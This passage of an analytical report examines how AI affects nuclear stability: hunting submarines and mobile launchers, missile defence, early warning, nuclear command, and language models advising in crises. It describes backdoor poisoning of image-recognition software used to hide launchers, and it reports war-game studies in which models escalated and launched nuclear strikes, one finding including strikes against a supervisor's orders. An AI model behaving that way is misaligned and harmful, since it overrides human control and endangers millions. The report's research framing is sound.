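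The defender can also search for the submarines that are hunting its own. If North would need 60 days on average to find South's submarine, and South's seabed sensors would need 20 days on average to find North's, the chance that South makes the first detection is (1/20) ÷ (1/20 + 1/60), or 75 per cent. South can improve its odds by laying more sensors, or by sending its own submarine past them to lead any follower into range.

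Stefanick argues that new technology favours the defender, mainly because a navy has more options close to home. It can use loud active sonar, connect sensors to shore by cable, recharge underwater drones and gather training data all year round. A distant attacker has to do everything quietly. A decoy can be as simple as a looped recording of a real submarine. Russia's Surrogat, an underwater drone with an advertised range of 1,400 km, can also imitate a submarine.

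Underwater drones would not easily track submarines across the open ocean. They run out of energy, so each would have to hand over the pursuit to another drone nearby. If drones can communicate over 10 km, covering 10 million square kilometres takes about 100,000 of them, all waiting in position. Better autonomy hardly changes that number, because the number depends on how far sound can carry a message without alerting the target.

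Some threats to missile submarines would be unintentional. Chinese missile and attack submarines use some of the same waters, so Chinese leaders could see an American campaign against the attack submarines as an attempt to disarm China.

### China's undersea sensor network

China's "Transparent Ocean" project is the most ambitious attempt to combine AI with sensors at sea. Horowitz describes five layers: listening posts on the seabed, buoys that relay their data, ships and aircraft, satellites, and AI software that would merge all the data into one picture. Chinese military writers call the software the "Deep Blue Brain".

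The network is still a prototype. Horowitz notes that the published work comes from universities and research institutes, and that the sensors and algorithms are still in development. Some parts are further along. According to Stefanick, China has been placing undersea surveillance systems near Hainan and Qingdao, and in 2017 it announced a plan to spend about $300 million over five years on a network in the South and East China Seas. Chinese researchers have also tested a quantum magnetic sensor on a drone, but the cube law suggests that covering a whole sea would take a huge number of these sensors.

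If the network works, it will mainly threaten American attack submarines near China, which could change the conventional balance around Taiwan. American missile submarines would be less exposed because they patrol thousands of kilometres away in the open ocean. China's own missile submarines would probably become safer, because American attack submarines hunt them. The network could therefore help crisis stability by making China's ability to retaliate more secure, but it could also make an invasion of Taiwan easier. The coastal sensors are near-term, but merging sensor data into a single picture probably is not.

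### Following a launcher from space

Crews can hide a mobile launcher in a tunnel or a wood, or drive it away. Ordinary cameras can't see it at night or through cloud, so the key sensor is synthetic aperture radar. A satellite sends radio pulses as it moves, and software combines the echoes as if one very long antenna had received them, which gives a sharp image in any weather.

Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* (2021), a research proposal, explains that radar satellites work in three modes. One can detect only moving targets, and another has a narrow field of view. If a launcher parks, the first mode can no longer detect it, and the satellite must look for it in a mode that may cover much less ground.

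Satellites in low orbit also pass out of sight, which leaves gaps. If a launcher drives at 40 km/h and nobody sees it for 15 minutes, it may be anywhere within 10 km of its last position, an area of

π × 10² ≈ 314 square kilometres.

A mobile missile launcher travelling at 40 km/h could be anywhere within 10 km after 15 minutes and anywhere within 40 km after an hour, a circle of about 5,000 square kilometres. Roads and mountains rule out much of that circle, but the area still grows with the square of the time. If, for illustration, one warhead could wreck a launcher anywhere within 3 km, an attacker would need at least 12 warheads to cover the smaller circle and 178 to cover the larger, which would use a large part of its arsenal on one launcher.

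The weapon's flight time adds to the gap. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the mobile launcher it is aimed at has time to drive 20 km, even if a satellite located the launcher at the moment of firing. To strike the launcher's more recent position, the attacker needs a weapon that can change its aim in flight and a link to send it that position.

AI can search images quickly and join sightings into a path, and it might also learn which bridges a unit can cross and which woods it prefers. None of this fills a gap in coverage. Software would be the main limit if coverage were continuous, but with an hour-long gap, the attacker would learn only where the launcher had been, even with perfect software.

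*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) makes the best-known case that hiding nuclear weapons is getting much harder. Countries have protected these weapons by hardening them, as in a concrete silo, or by concealing them. More accurate missiles have made hardening less effective, and better remote sensing has done the same to concealment. Lieber and Press concluded that the United States should improve its ability to destroy enemy nuclear forces and avoid cutting its own arsenal.

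Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas responded to them in an exchange titled *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019). A proposal from the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program* (2021), written by someone with a background in physics, makes a more technical objection. It argues that analysts who think launchers are vulnerable have played down regular gaps in surveillance of tens of minutes, during which launchers can move tens of kilometres unseen, and that their opponents have missed this weakness too. The proposal describes research that has yet to be done, so it carries less weight than a finished study, but the arithmetic of the gaps supports its argument.

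Li's 2007 Chinese analysis, *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, reached the more balanced conclusion that neither side could be fully confident. Li doubted that a planned American constellation of radar satellites could persistently track China's DF-31 missiles if China took fairly simple countermeasures. But he also found that the missiles' survival was not guaranteed, because the United States had so many nuclear weapons. His conclusion still seems right. There are far more satellites now, so the gaps in coverage are shorter, but China has also built many more missiles.

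Software that flags vehicles in satellite images is in use, but no public record shows how well it finds hidden nuclear launchers. The evidence supports rating that use no higher than "funded programme, possibly operational".

### Decoys and fooled software

A decoy only has to fool the sensors used to search for it. An inflatable launcher may fool a camera, but to fool a radar it needs metal parts of roughly the right shape. The defender can also jam the satellite's radar. Stefanick distinguishes two methods, overwhelming the radar with noise and sending it false echoes, which make objects appear in the image where there are none. False echoes need less power, but the defender has to know the satellite's position very accurately.

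Like the filters in the earlier example, software that rejects decoys also rejects some real launchers. Suppose South has 100 launchers and 400 decoys, and North's software rejects 90 per cent of the decoys and 5 per cent of the launchers. North's target list shrinks from 500 to 135, so it needs far fewer missiles, but five launchers survive because North never fires at them. To avoid missing launchers, North would have to keep more decoys on its list, which would take more missiles.

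Using AI to analyze satellite images creates ways to hide that wouldn't fool a person. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) examines these threats, drawing on several kinds of experiments. In some, researchers design a printed patch that makes a detection program overlook the object under it. Others involve backdoor attacks, in which someone slips altered pictures into the training data so that the program behaves normally until a particular mark appears in an image. An army that had planted such a backdoor could hide its launchers by painting the mark on them on the first day of a war.

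These tricks have weaknesses. A pattern that fools one program may not fool another, paint does not affect radar images, and a person checking the picture would still see a lorry. The tricks work best when there are too many pictures for people to check, which is also when an attacker most needs AI. The attacker may not discover the deception until the missiles are launched, so even a small chance of it should make a cautious government hesitate to attack.

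### Stopping the survivors

Missile defence is the last part of a disarming strike, and it matters most when few missiles are left to stop. If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 targets, it has a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all and a 92 per cent chance of leaving no more than two. If each surviving target had one missile, a defence that could reliably stop two missiles would raise the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation from 37 to 92 per cent.

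AI can help a missile defence track incoming objects, tell warheads from decoys and assign interceptors to targets, but it doesn't increase the number of interceptors. Pimpale puts the American ground-based system at 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of a hit. If the shots are independent and there are no decoys, firing four at each missile gives a 96 per cent chance of stopping it. The 44 interceptors would then cover 11 missiles, with about a 63 per cent chance of stopping them all. If AI raised each interceptor's chance of a hit to 80 per cent, the chance of stopping all 11 would rise to about 98 per cent. But no interceptors would be left for a twelfth missile, and a single submarine can carry a dozen or more.

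Interceptors in orbit could attack missiles soon after launch, while their engines are still burning and before they release decoys. The United States is pursuing this as part of its Golden Dome programme. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) finds that this would take several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, at an initial cost of tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. Satellites in low orbit also fall back to Earth, so the interceptors would need replacing.

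The number is so large because most interceptors are over the wrong part of the world at any moment, and the rest have little time to reach the missile. To take an example with invented numbers, suppose a missile burns for 180 seconds and the defence needs 60 seconds to detect it and decide. An interceptor flying at 6 km a second then has 120 seconds, enough to cover 720 km. If AI cut the delay to 30 seconds, the interceptor could cover 900 km, and the defence would need about 36 per cent fewer interceptors. An opponent could cancel that gain by building missiles that burn for 30 seconds less. Burn time is a key factor in the calculations of Stein and colleagues, who also think that Russia and China could easily develop highly effective countermeasures.

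AI might improve missile defence in the near term, but it is unlikely to let the United States stop a large Russian or Chinese retaliation. The improvement could matter much sooner against a country with only a few long-range missiles.

### Could AI-driven research remove the obstacles together?

Sanchez and Stefanick examine what AI can do in sonar and search planning, while Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, considers what happens if AI does most of the engineering. Pimpale argues that cost, not physics, has kept a disarming strike out of reach. By the mid-2030s, AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture. The country with the best AI could then build radar satellites, underwater drones, accurate missiles and interceptors all at once. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which in Pimpale's estimate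 might reduce the deaths from a strike from millions to tens of thousands and weaken the nuclear taboo.

If the obstacles to a disarming strike all come from the high cost of engineering, one advance could ease all of them. This would weaken a common reason for thinking such a strike is remote, which is that an attacker would have to solve many separate problems.

Cost is an obstacle for interceptors. Stein and colleagues give a range that includes $200 billion for 20,000 interceptors, or $10 million each. Pimpale suggests about 100,000, which would cost $1 trillion at that price. If the price fell tenfold, they would cost $100 billion.

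Pimpale's own figures make a tenfold cut look difficult, though. At two American rocket companies, research and administration made up roughly half to two-thirds of spending, and production made up 31 to 51 per cent. If AI did all the research and administration for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of only two to three. For a tenfold cut, production costs would also have to fall by a factor of three to five. Pimpale answers that the price of the parts includes a lot of hidden engineering work. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its components may be worth a few thousand. That is a good example, but it doesn't show that rocket fuel, factories and launches will get cheaper at the same rate.

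A tenfold cut might not be enough either. In Pimpale's illustration, a $10 million interceptor faces a $1 million missile, so a tenfold cut would only make the two cost the same. The attacker comes out ahead when the interceptor costs $100,000, which is a hundredfold cut.

The deeper disagreement is about submarines. Pimpale expects large numbers of radar and lidar satellites to expose them and underwater drones to track them afterwards. Cheap satellites would shorten the time between observations, which is a serious threat to mobile launchers, but they would not enable lidar to penetrate cloud or strengthen the wake of a slow, deep submarine. For Pimpale to be right about submarines, AI would have to discover a better way of detecting them, and nobody can say how likely that is.

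Progress in 2026 makes the argument more plausible than it would have been a year or two ago. In a longer essay, Pimpale expected AI to complete multi-day software tasks by itself in the early 2030s. That forecast looks too slow, because as of December 2026 the best models often finish programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics. These advances should speed up signal processing, satellite design and simulation, and they are a reason to recheck Sanchez's verdict on sonar every year.

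AI has progressed fastest at work that a computer can check, but a wake detector has to be tested with a real submarine and satellite, including in bad weather. Pimpale accepts that experiments will eventually limit the pace of progress, and estimates that a country would need two to five years to build the necessary systems after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. He puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. Unless AI widens that lead by speeding up its own development, which Pimpale thinks it may, China will have similar tools before the satellites are in orbit, and could use them to design quieter submarines and better decoys.

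As with other capabilities, belief alone could alarm a rival. If China's leaders thought the United States was two years from being able to disarm them, they might even attack the satellites while there was still time. Thousands of new interceptors would be impossible to hide, so rivals would fear a disarming strike years before it was possible. That fear could therefore be near-term even though the strike itself is not.

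### Which countries are most exposed?

The odds that a disarming strike would succeed depend on how many targets there are, how well they are hidden and who is searching for them. These grades are judgements about an attack by the most capable likely opponent, up to about the end of 2029.

| Country | What it hides | Main protection | Chance that AI-aided search makes it possible to disarm |
|---|---|---|---|
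| United States | Submarines | Tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean | Remote |
| Russia | Submarines and mobile launchers | A large, varied force and defended waters | Very low |
| China | Submarines and mobile launchers | A growing force and defended waters | Low and probably falling |
| Britain and France | Submarines | Very quiet boats in a large ocean | Very low, with little margin for error |
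| India and Pakistan | Mostly mobile launchers | Dispersal, and the limits of each other's sensors | Low against each other, higher against a superpower |
| North Korea | Mobile launchers | Tunnels, mountains and decoys | Highest of the group, but far from certain |

The survival of China's nuclear forces depends on whether it adds launchers faster than an attacker gets better at finding them. Lieber and Press (2023), in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, expected China's deployed arsenal to grow from about 350 warheads to 700 within a few years, and cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. Adding launchers quickly reduces an attacker's chance of destroying them all. If the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each target, its chance of destroying every one falls from 37 per cent with 100 targets to 5 per cent with 300.

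That arithmetic applies less well to Britain and France. Britain normally has one missile submarine at sea, so an attacker would need to find only that one outside port. The force's protection depends almost entirely on how hard that submarine is to find. If Sanchez is wrong about sonar, Britain's force would become vulnerable long before Russia's.

North Korea is small, and American and South Korean sensors can watch it from close by. Shorter gaps between satellite passes and faster image analysis help most against forces confined to an area like this. North Korea can't enlarge the area where its forces hide, and its cheapest responses are to dig more tunnels, build more decoys and be ready to fire sooner.

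## Early warning and nuclear command

A country that must be ready to fire sooner relies more on its warning of an attack. Computers have helped provide that warning for decades, but there is no public evidence that any government lets machine learning decide whether an attack is real or how to respond. Armed forces will probably use AI first for maintenance and network security, where most mistakes do limited harm. AI that judges whether an attack is under way is probably further off, but a mistake in that judgment could start a nuclear war.

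### Six tasks

According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* by the retired Air Force general John Shanahan (2025), American doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions: managing forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing forces. Dividing the work by what the software would do is more useful for judging AI.

| Task | What AI could do | What is publicly known | Harm from an error |
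|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting launches | Pick rocket flames and missile tracks out of sensor data | Partly automated systems in use, machine learning unconfirmed | Very high, though other sensors may catch it |
| Assessing an attack | Combine all the evidence into one judgement | No confirmed use | Extreme |
| Planning | Draft and check war plans, choose missile routes | Use in conventional planning, nuclear use unconfirmed | Low in peacetime, high in war |
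| Communicating | Route messages, find working links, spot intruders | Work on network security under way | High if an order gets lost or altered |
| Authorising | Order a launch without a person | No known use | Extreme |
| Maintaining equipment | Predict which parts will fail | Use on ordinary aircraft, nuclear use unconfirmed | Usually low |

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) notes that existing American warning systems are semi-automated. Sources disagree about how much AI has been added since. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. Six months later, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) described AI as already present in some components of those systems, in a report on a meeting of more than 60 specialists.

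They may be using different definitions. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and software that checks one of them for intruders could count as AI in nuclear command or as ordinary computer security. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) mentions work on that kind of security, and says the Pentagon is clearly giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

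### Which uses are lower-risk?

Herbert Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, gives six marks of a lower-risk use. The table applies them to three tasks.

| Mark of lower risk | Predicting failures in missile parts | Choosing cruise-missile routes in peacetime | Judging whether an attack is under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes cost little | Usually | Yes, while the plan stays on paper | No |
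| Civilian firms do something similar | Yes | Partly | No |
| People have time to check | Yes | Yes, often months | Minutes at most |
| There is a clear right answer to compare with | Yes, the part fails or it doesn't | Partly, in simulations | Not until warheads land |
| The rest of the system works without it | Yes | Yes | Only if officers keep other sources |
| Something can limit the damage | Yes, inspections and spares | Yes, staff can reject the route | Only before a launch |

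Lin thinks the case for a use gets stronger as it meets more of the marks, but doesn't add them into a score because they measure different things. Uses range from auto-complete in the word processor an officer uses to write a report, which nobody objects to, to the decision to launch, where Lin considers the use of AI absurd on its face.

The danger also depends on a country's forces. Missiles in silos are vulnerable to a first strike, so a government may plan to launch them on warning. A country that relies on submarines at sea can wait to see whether anything explodes. The same warning software is therefore less dangerous in Britain, which relies on submarines, than in Russia or the United States, which also have missiles in silos.

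### Automation without machine learning

In September 1983 a Soviet warning system called Oko falsely indicated an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that it was a malfunction. If he had trusted the system, Soviet leaders might have ordered retaliation.

In November 1979, a training tape in an operational warning computer caused an American false alarm, and nobody has explained how it got there. Lin thinks an AI system that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the tape for a real attack, because a realistic training tape contains the data that a real attack would produce. Somebody had to look beyond the sensor data to recognise the mistake.

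The Soviet Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, automated a later step. In Schwartz and Horowitz's account (*Out of the Loop*, 2025), once someone had switched the system on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a link to the country's leaders. If the link was dead, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker. Horowitz adds that most accounts include rockets that would broadcast the launch order, but that people still disagree about how the system worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

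Oko and Perimeter did not use machine learning. Perimeter may have helped stability in one way, because leaders who expect retaliation to follow their deaths have less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. But it could also fail in a new way, because an accidental nuclear explosion on Soviet soil, together with a broken communications link, would have produced the same sensor readings as a successful American attack.

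### Why warning lacks training data

Satellites have recorded many test launches and space launches, so a model can learn what a rocket's flame looks like. But no country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another, so there is no real data on what all the sensors together would detect during such an attack. Horowitz points out that developers would have to train the model on simulated attacks, which makes the model more likely to be flawed.

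A simulation contains only what its authors thought of. If they assume that every attack begins with hundreds of launches, the model may fail to flag a small attack. If they leave out research rockets launched from unusual places, it may misclassify one as a missile.

Judging intentions with software is even harder. In the 1980s the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Its users selected information for it that tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggression. Schwartz and Horowitz, citing a later US government review, write that this bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise.

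### What is an alarm worth?

Suppose the chance of a real attack in any week is one in a million. A warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm in one week out of 10,000, or about once in 190 years. Over an imaginary 10 billion weeks, that gives

- 10,000 attacks × 0.99 = 9,900 true alarms
- 10 billion weeks × 1/10,000 = 1,000,000 false alarms

So only about 1 per cent of the alarms are right, even though the system is extremely reliable. Software for finding missile launchers has the same base-rate problem.

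Adding a second sensor that is just as good, and counting only the weeks when both raise an alarm, reduces false alarms. For example, a satellite can detect the heat of a rocket engine while a radar detects echoes from the missile itself. If their errors are independent, both will detect 9,801 of the attacks, and both will give a false alarm in only 100 weeks. About 99 per cent of the double alarms will then come from real attacks, but the pair will miss 2 per cent of attacks instead of 1.

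The improvement depends almost entirely on whether the systems' errors are independent. Suppose developers train one model to read satellite data and another to read radar data, using the same set of simulated attacks for both. The sensors still work in different ways, but the models' training data has the same gaps, so both models could classify a harmless event that the simulations left out as an attack.

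| When one system gives a false alarm, how often the other does too | Share of double alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 time in 10,000 (independent) | 99% |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 91% |
| 1 time in 100 | 49% |
| 1 time in 10 | 9% |
| Every time | 1% |

If the models share only one false alarm in 100, an alarm from both is no more likely to be real than false. False alarms are too rare for anyone to measure such a small overlap from experience. More tests on the same simulations wouldn't reveal it either. Separate teams with separate simulations would help, and so would keeping one warning channel that uses only handwritten rules.

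How much an alarm should worry leaders also depends on how likely they already thought an attack was. With a single sensor, an alarm is 1 per cent likely to be right if the chance of an attack that week is one in a million, 50 per cent if it is one in 10,000, and 91 per cent if it is one in 1,000. It is therefore rational for leaders to take an alarm more seriously in a crisis, which makes a false alarm much more dangerous then.

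AI outside the nuclear system can therefore make a false alarm more convincing. Suppose the real chance of an attack is one in a million, but a leader believes it is one in 1,000 because of faulty intelligence software or a language model advising a commander. The leader will think an alarm is 91 per cent likely to be right when the true figure is 1 per cent. Shanahan worries about this indirect influence, especially because leaders may not know that AI shaped the intelligence they read. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

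### Would an officer overrule the machine?

Suppose 1 per cent of a machine's alarms are real, and an officer who sees only its output stops three-quarters of the false ones and passes on 95 per cent of the real ones. Just under 4 per cent of the alarms passed on would then be real. To do much better, the officer would need information that the machine doesn't have.

Automation bias could further weaken the check. In 2003 the American Patriot air-defence system contributed to two friendly-fire accidents that killed three people. Its automated tracking and identification failed, and its crews routinely relied on the automatic settings.

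*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this bias in a military setting. The researchers surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a partly or fully obscured picture belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, randomly right or wrong, labelled as coming from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could keep or change their answer.

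Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from AI, those who knew least about AI switched about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with a little more knowledge and experience, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. People who had got every practice round right also switched less often than those who had got them all wrong. The researchers conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that much more knowledge makes them more careful.

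The switching rate alone doesn't measure bias, because changing a wrong answer after good advice is sensible. The participants were also ordinary members of the public with nothing at stake. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this matters little for a simple identification task. But it matters more for nuclear warning, where officers have years of training and an error could kill millions.

A newer experiment suggests that training does help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) finds that people at the US Military Academy are less prone to automation bias than the general public and more realistic about what AI can do. However, participants in an experiment may expect the machine to be wrong sometimes. A warning officer could serve a whole career without seeing a serious false alarm, and so would have little practice at doubting the system.

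### Automated nuclear threats

A government might also automate a launch to frighten an opponent. Threats to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power are hard to believe, because carrying them out would invite retaliation. Schelling compared such confrontations to two drivers heading straight for each other, where one can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. An automated launch system would make a threat more believable in a similar way, because a computer would launch regardless of the consequences unless someone programmed it to take them into account.

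Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on 800 members of the British public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 members of Parliament in October 2024. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. All participants first read a vague warning. Members of the public then read one explicit nuclear threat, either one that left the decision to President Putin or one that an AI system would carry out automatically. The members of Parliament read both threats, in random order.

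In the first study, 35 per cent of participants thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the vague warning, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit nuclear threat, whether automated or not. Support for using missiles and strike aircraft fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Automation made the explicit threat more credible. Participants who read the automated version put the chance of nuclear use more than 12 percentage points higher than those who read the non-automated version, and 20 per cent of them strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 11 per cent of the other group.

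The first study told participants that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The later two dropped that sentence. All three found some evidence that automation makes a threat more credible or effective, but the researchers call that evidence somewhat inconsistent. The public thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, while the members of Parliament did not.

The scenario makes the threat more believable than it would be in reality, because participants learn that British and American intelligence have confirmed the system is switched on. Real agencies would have great trouble confirming what a computer is programmed to do. A government could therefore bluff or, much worse, build a real system that its opponent takes for a bluff.

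Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, think an aggressor might be tempted to use automation to protect a conquest. They contrast this use with Perimeter, which was meant to guarantee retaliation after an American attack. Even with very little AI, a system for protecting a conquest would greatly increase the chance that a limited war became nuclear. But leaders have a strong reason not to build one, because they would lose control of their own escalation.

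### Overtrust, undertrust and calibration

Horowitz argues that AI's effect on stability will change as people gain experience with it. At first, users trust a new technology more than it deserves. After disappointments and accidents, they trust it too little, even though it has improved. Eventually their expectations match what it can do, which he calls calibration.

The first stage is the most dangerous, because officers may believe a false alarm or a government may rely on surveillance that doesn't work. In the second stage, officers may ignore a good system that could expose a false warning. Horowitz gives the example of Union generals in the American Civil War, who kept using familiar muzzle-loading rifles when better ones were available. He adds that slightly too little trust could be an advantage in missile warning, since it would protect against automation bias.

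Nuclear warning may never reach the third stage. People learn how far to trust a weather forecast by seeing the next day's weather, but warning officers almost never see a real attack or a serious false alarm. Developers may also replace the model every year or two, and experience with one version may be a poor guide to the next. Exercises can provide some practice, but only in simulation.

Horowitz argues that a government confident it could retaliate after an attack has little reason to risk automating its warning or launch systems, while one that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first minutes has much more. He suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted than the United States. Autocratic leaders may also want automation because it reduces the number of people who could refuse a launch order.

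If he is right, software that finds mobile launchers could have a second harmful effect. If North gets better at finding South's launchers, South might respond by letting software decide more quickly whether an attack is under way. A fault in South's software could then start a war that North never intended.

Horowitz presents this as theory and says there is too little evidence to test it. Perimeter fits the pattern, since Soviet leaders feared an attack that would kill them before they could respond. But a single system is weak evidence of how today's governments will behave.

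### Could AI buy time?

The case for AI in warning is that people are slow and get tired, and a false alarm is most dangerous when there is no time to check it. In the earlier example, faster checking gave the leader 13 minutes to decide instead of 8. Horowitz thinks extra time could allow more careful thinking. He also doubts that armed forces would knowingly field an unreliable warning system, because they want their systems to work.

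AI could also look for signs that an alarm is false, for instance by checking it against announced space launches or the training schedule. Suppose a checking program correctly rejects 90 per cent of false alarms and wrongly rejects 1 per cent of real ones. The share of remaining alarms that are real would rise from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. Most would still be false, but a leader would face a tenth as many false alarms as before.

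Some uses of AI outside early warning could reduce risk. Lin suggests that AI could help monitor whether the people who handle nuclear weapons remain fit for the job, with humans reviewing anything it flags. It could also search a country's command network for weaknesses before an enemy finds them in a cyber attack.

In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, by contrast, Slovic and Lin (2026) expect current AI to overwhelm leaders with information and speed up escalation. Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists meeting also saw value in slowness because it gives diplomats time to talk.

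These views are easier to reconcile if AI is allowed to cast doubt on an alarm but not to raise one or make it look more certain. A program under this rule could help prevent an accidental war, and its worst mistake would be to dismiss a real attack. A country with submarines safely at sea could still retaliate after that mistake, so it would be more willing to accept the rule than a country that might lose all its weapons. An attacker might also learn to disguise its missiles as something the program classifies as harmless.

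### Promises of human control

In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not binding, but it was important because it was the first time China had publicly agreed to this with the United States.

Britain, France and the United States had already made similar commitments in 2022. The American one is to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions about nuclear use. The word "informing" suggests that it covers warning and assessment too. The statement with China, however, refers only to the decision itself, so an AI system used to warn either president of an attack would arguably fall outside it.

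Even the broader promise to leave the decision to a human may not achieve much. Lin imagines a fully automated chain that turns satellite data into a confident recommendation for the national leader. The leader would still decide, but would know only what the software had reported.

Scharre and Depp judge that progress since 2024 has been modest. Sixty countries have endorsed an American-led declaration on military AI. An early draft included human control of nuclear weapons, but Shanahan notes that the final version doesn't mention nuclear weapons. In November 2026, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* was still calling for agreements to turn the broad principle of human control into working safeguards.

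A treaty would be very hard to verify. Lin points out that inspectors can't tell what a computer does without seeing the code it is running, and a government could easily disguise that code. He expects more from limits governments set for themselves, because these don't depend on trusting a rival.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for regular independent reviews of how nuclear systems could fail, updated to cover AI. A review could check whether a country's leader would receive at least one assessment of an attack that did not depend on machine learning. It could also test whether officers reject a false alarm when every screen shows an attack.

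## Language models advising commanders in a crisis

A general whose opponent has just moved missile launchers out of garrison could ask a large language model to summarise the past day, predict the opponent's next step or rank the possible responses. Military staffs already use software with these capabilities for planning, but no public evidence shows that a national leader has relied on it to decide whether to threaten or use force. In experiments, the advice changes so much with the wording of the question, and even when the same question is repeated, that a single answer deserves little trust.

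### From planning aid to crisis adviser

In July 2023 the Pentagon was testing five language models on planning for a simulated conflict (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*). Two years later the US government was already using such models to plan for scenarios and suggest courses of action, according to Elbaum and Panter (2025, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*). In their example of a future use, a staff officer at US European Command gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. Since then the Pentagon has given millions of its staff access to general-purpose models and announced agents that offer commanders target options. Public accounts don't show how often anyone asks these systems about a crisis.

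An officer who uses a language model to draft a plan in peacetime has weeks to find the mistakes, but one who asks the same program in a crisis whether to fire, threaten or back down may have an hour. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that AI may give commanders under pressure a list of options that leaves out more creative solutions. All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have made some form of promise to keep humans in control, but those promises don't rule this out.

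### The early experiments

Rivera and colleagues ran war games in which eight copies of the same model each led an imaginary country for 14 simulated days. Each day, every copy chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear strike, and no person could intervene. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations, with ten games for each combination.

All five models escalated at first, sometimes in sudden jumps, and none significantly de-escalated over a game. Nuclear strikes were rare except from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, where they made up about 7 per cent of actions. Its explanation for one strike was "We have it! Let's use it." Strikes made up 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and the standard GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched one.

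*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a simulated crisis between American and Chinese vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The experts worked in 48 teams and had 21 possible actions over two moves, with no nuclear option. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams facing the same crisis. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models resembled the experts less.

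Some of the differences matter for advice. When the researchers added the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed with each other, even when the researchers told them to. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the models' choices. A model that plays a pacifist and a sociopath the same way can't predict how a particular foreign leader will behave.

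These models are long out of date, but the pattern has not disappeared. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that in 2025 Xu and colleagues found catastrophic behaviour in simulations with 12 later models, including nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

Elbaum and Panter showed that a user can easily change the result. They repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with one small model, Mistral 7B, and added fewer than 50 words asking it to think about ways to de-escalate. The average escalation score fell by 57 per cent and there were no nuclear strikes. Reducing the randomness of the model's output lowered the score by 48 per cent. They conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature. But a similarly short instruction could presumably raise the score, and a frightened staff might write one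 without realising its effect.

### Payne's simulated crises

The best-known recent experiment is by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

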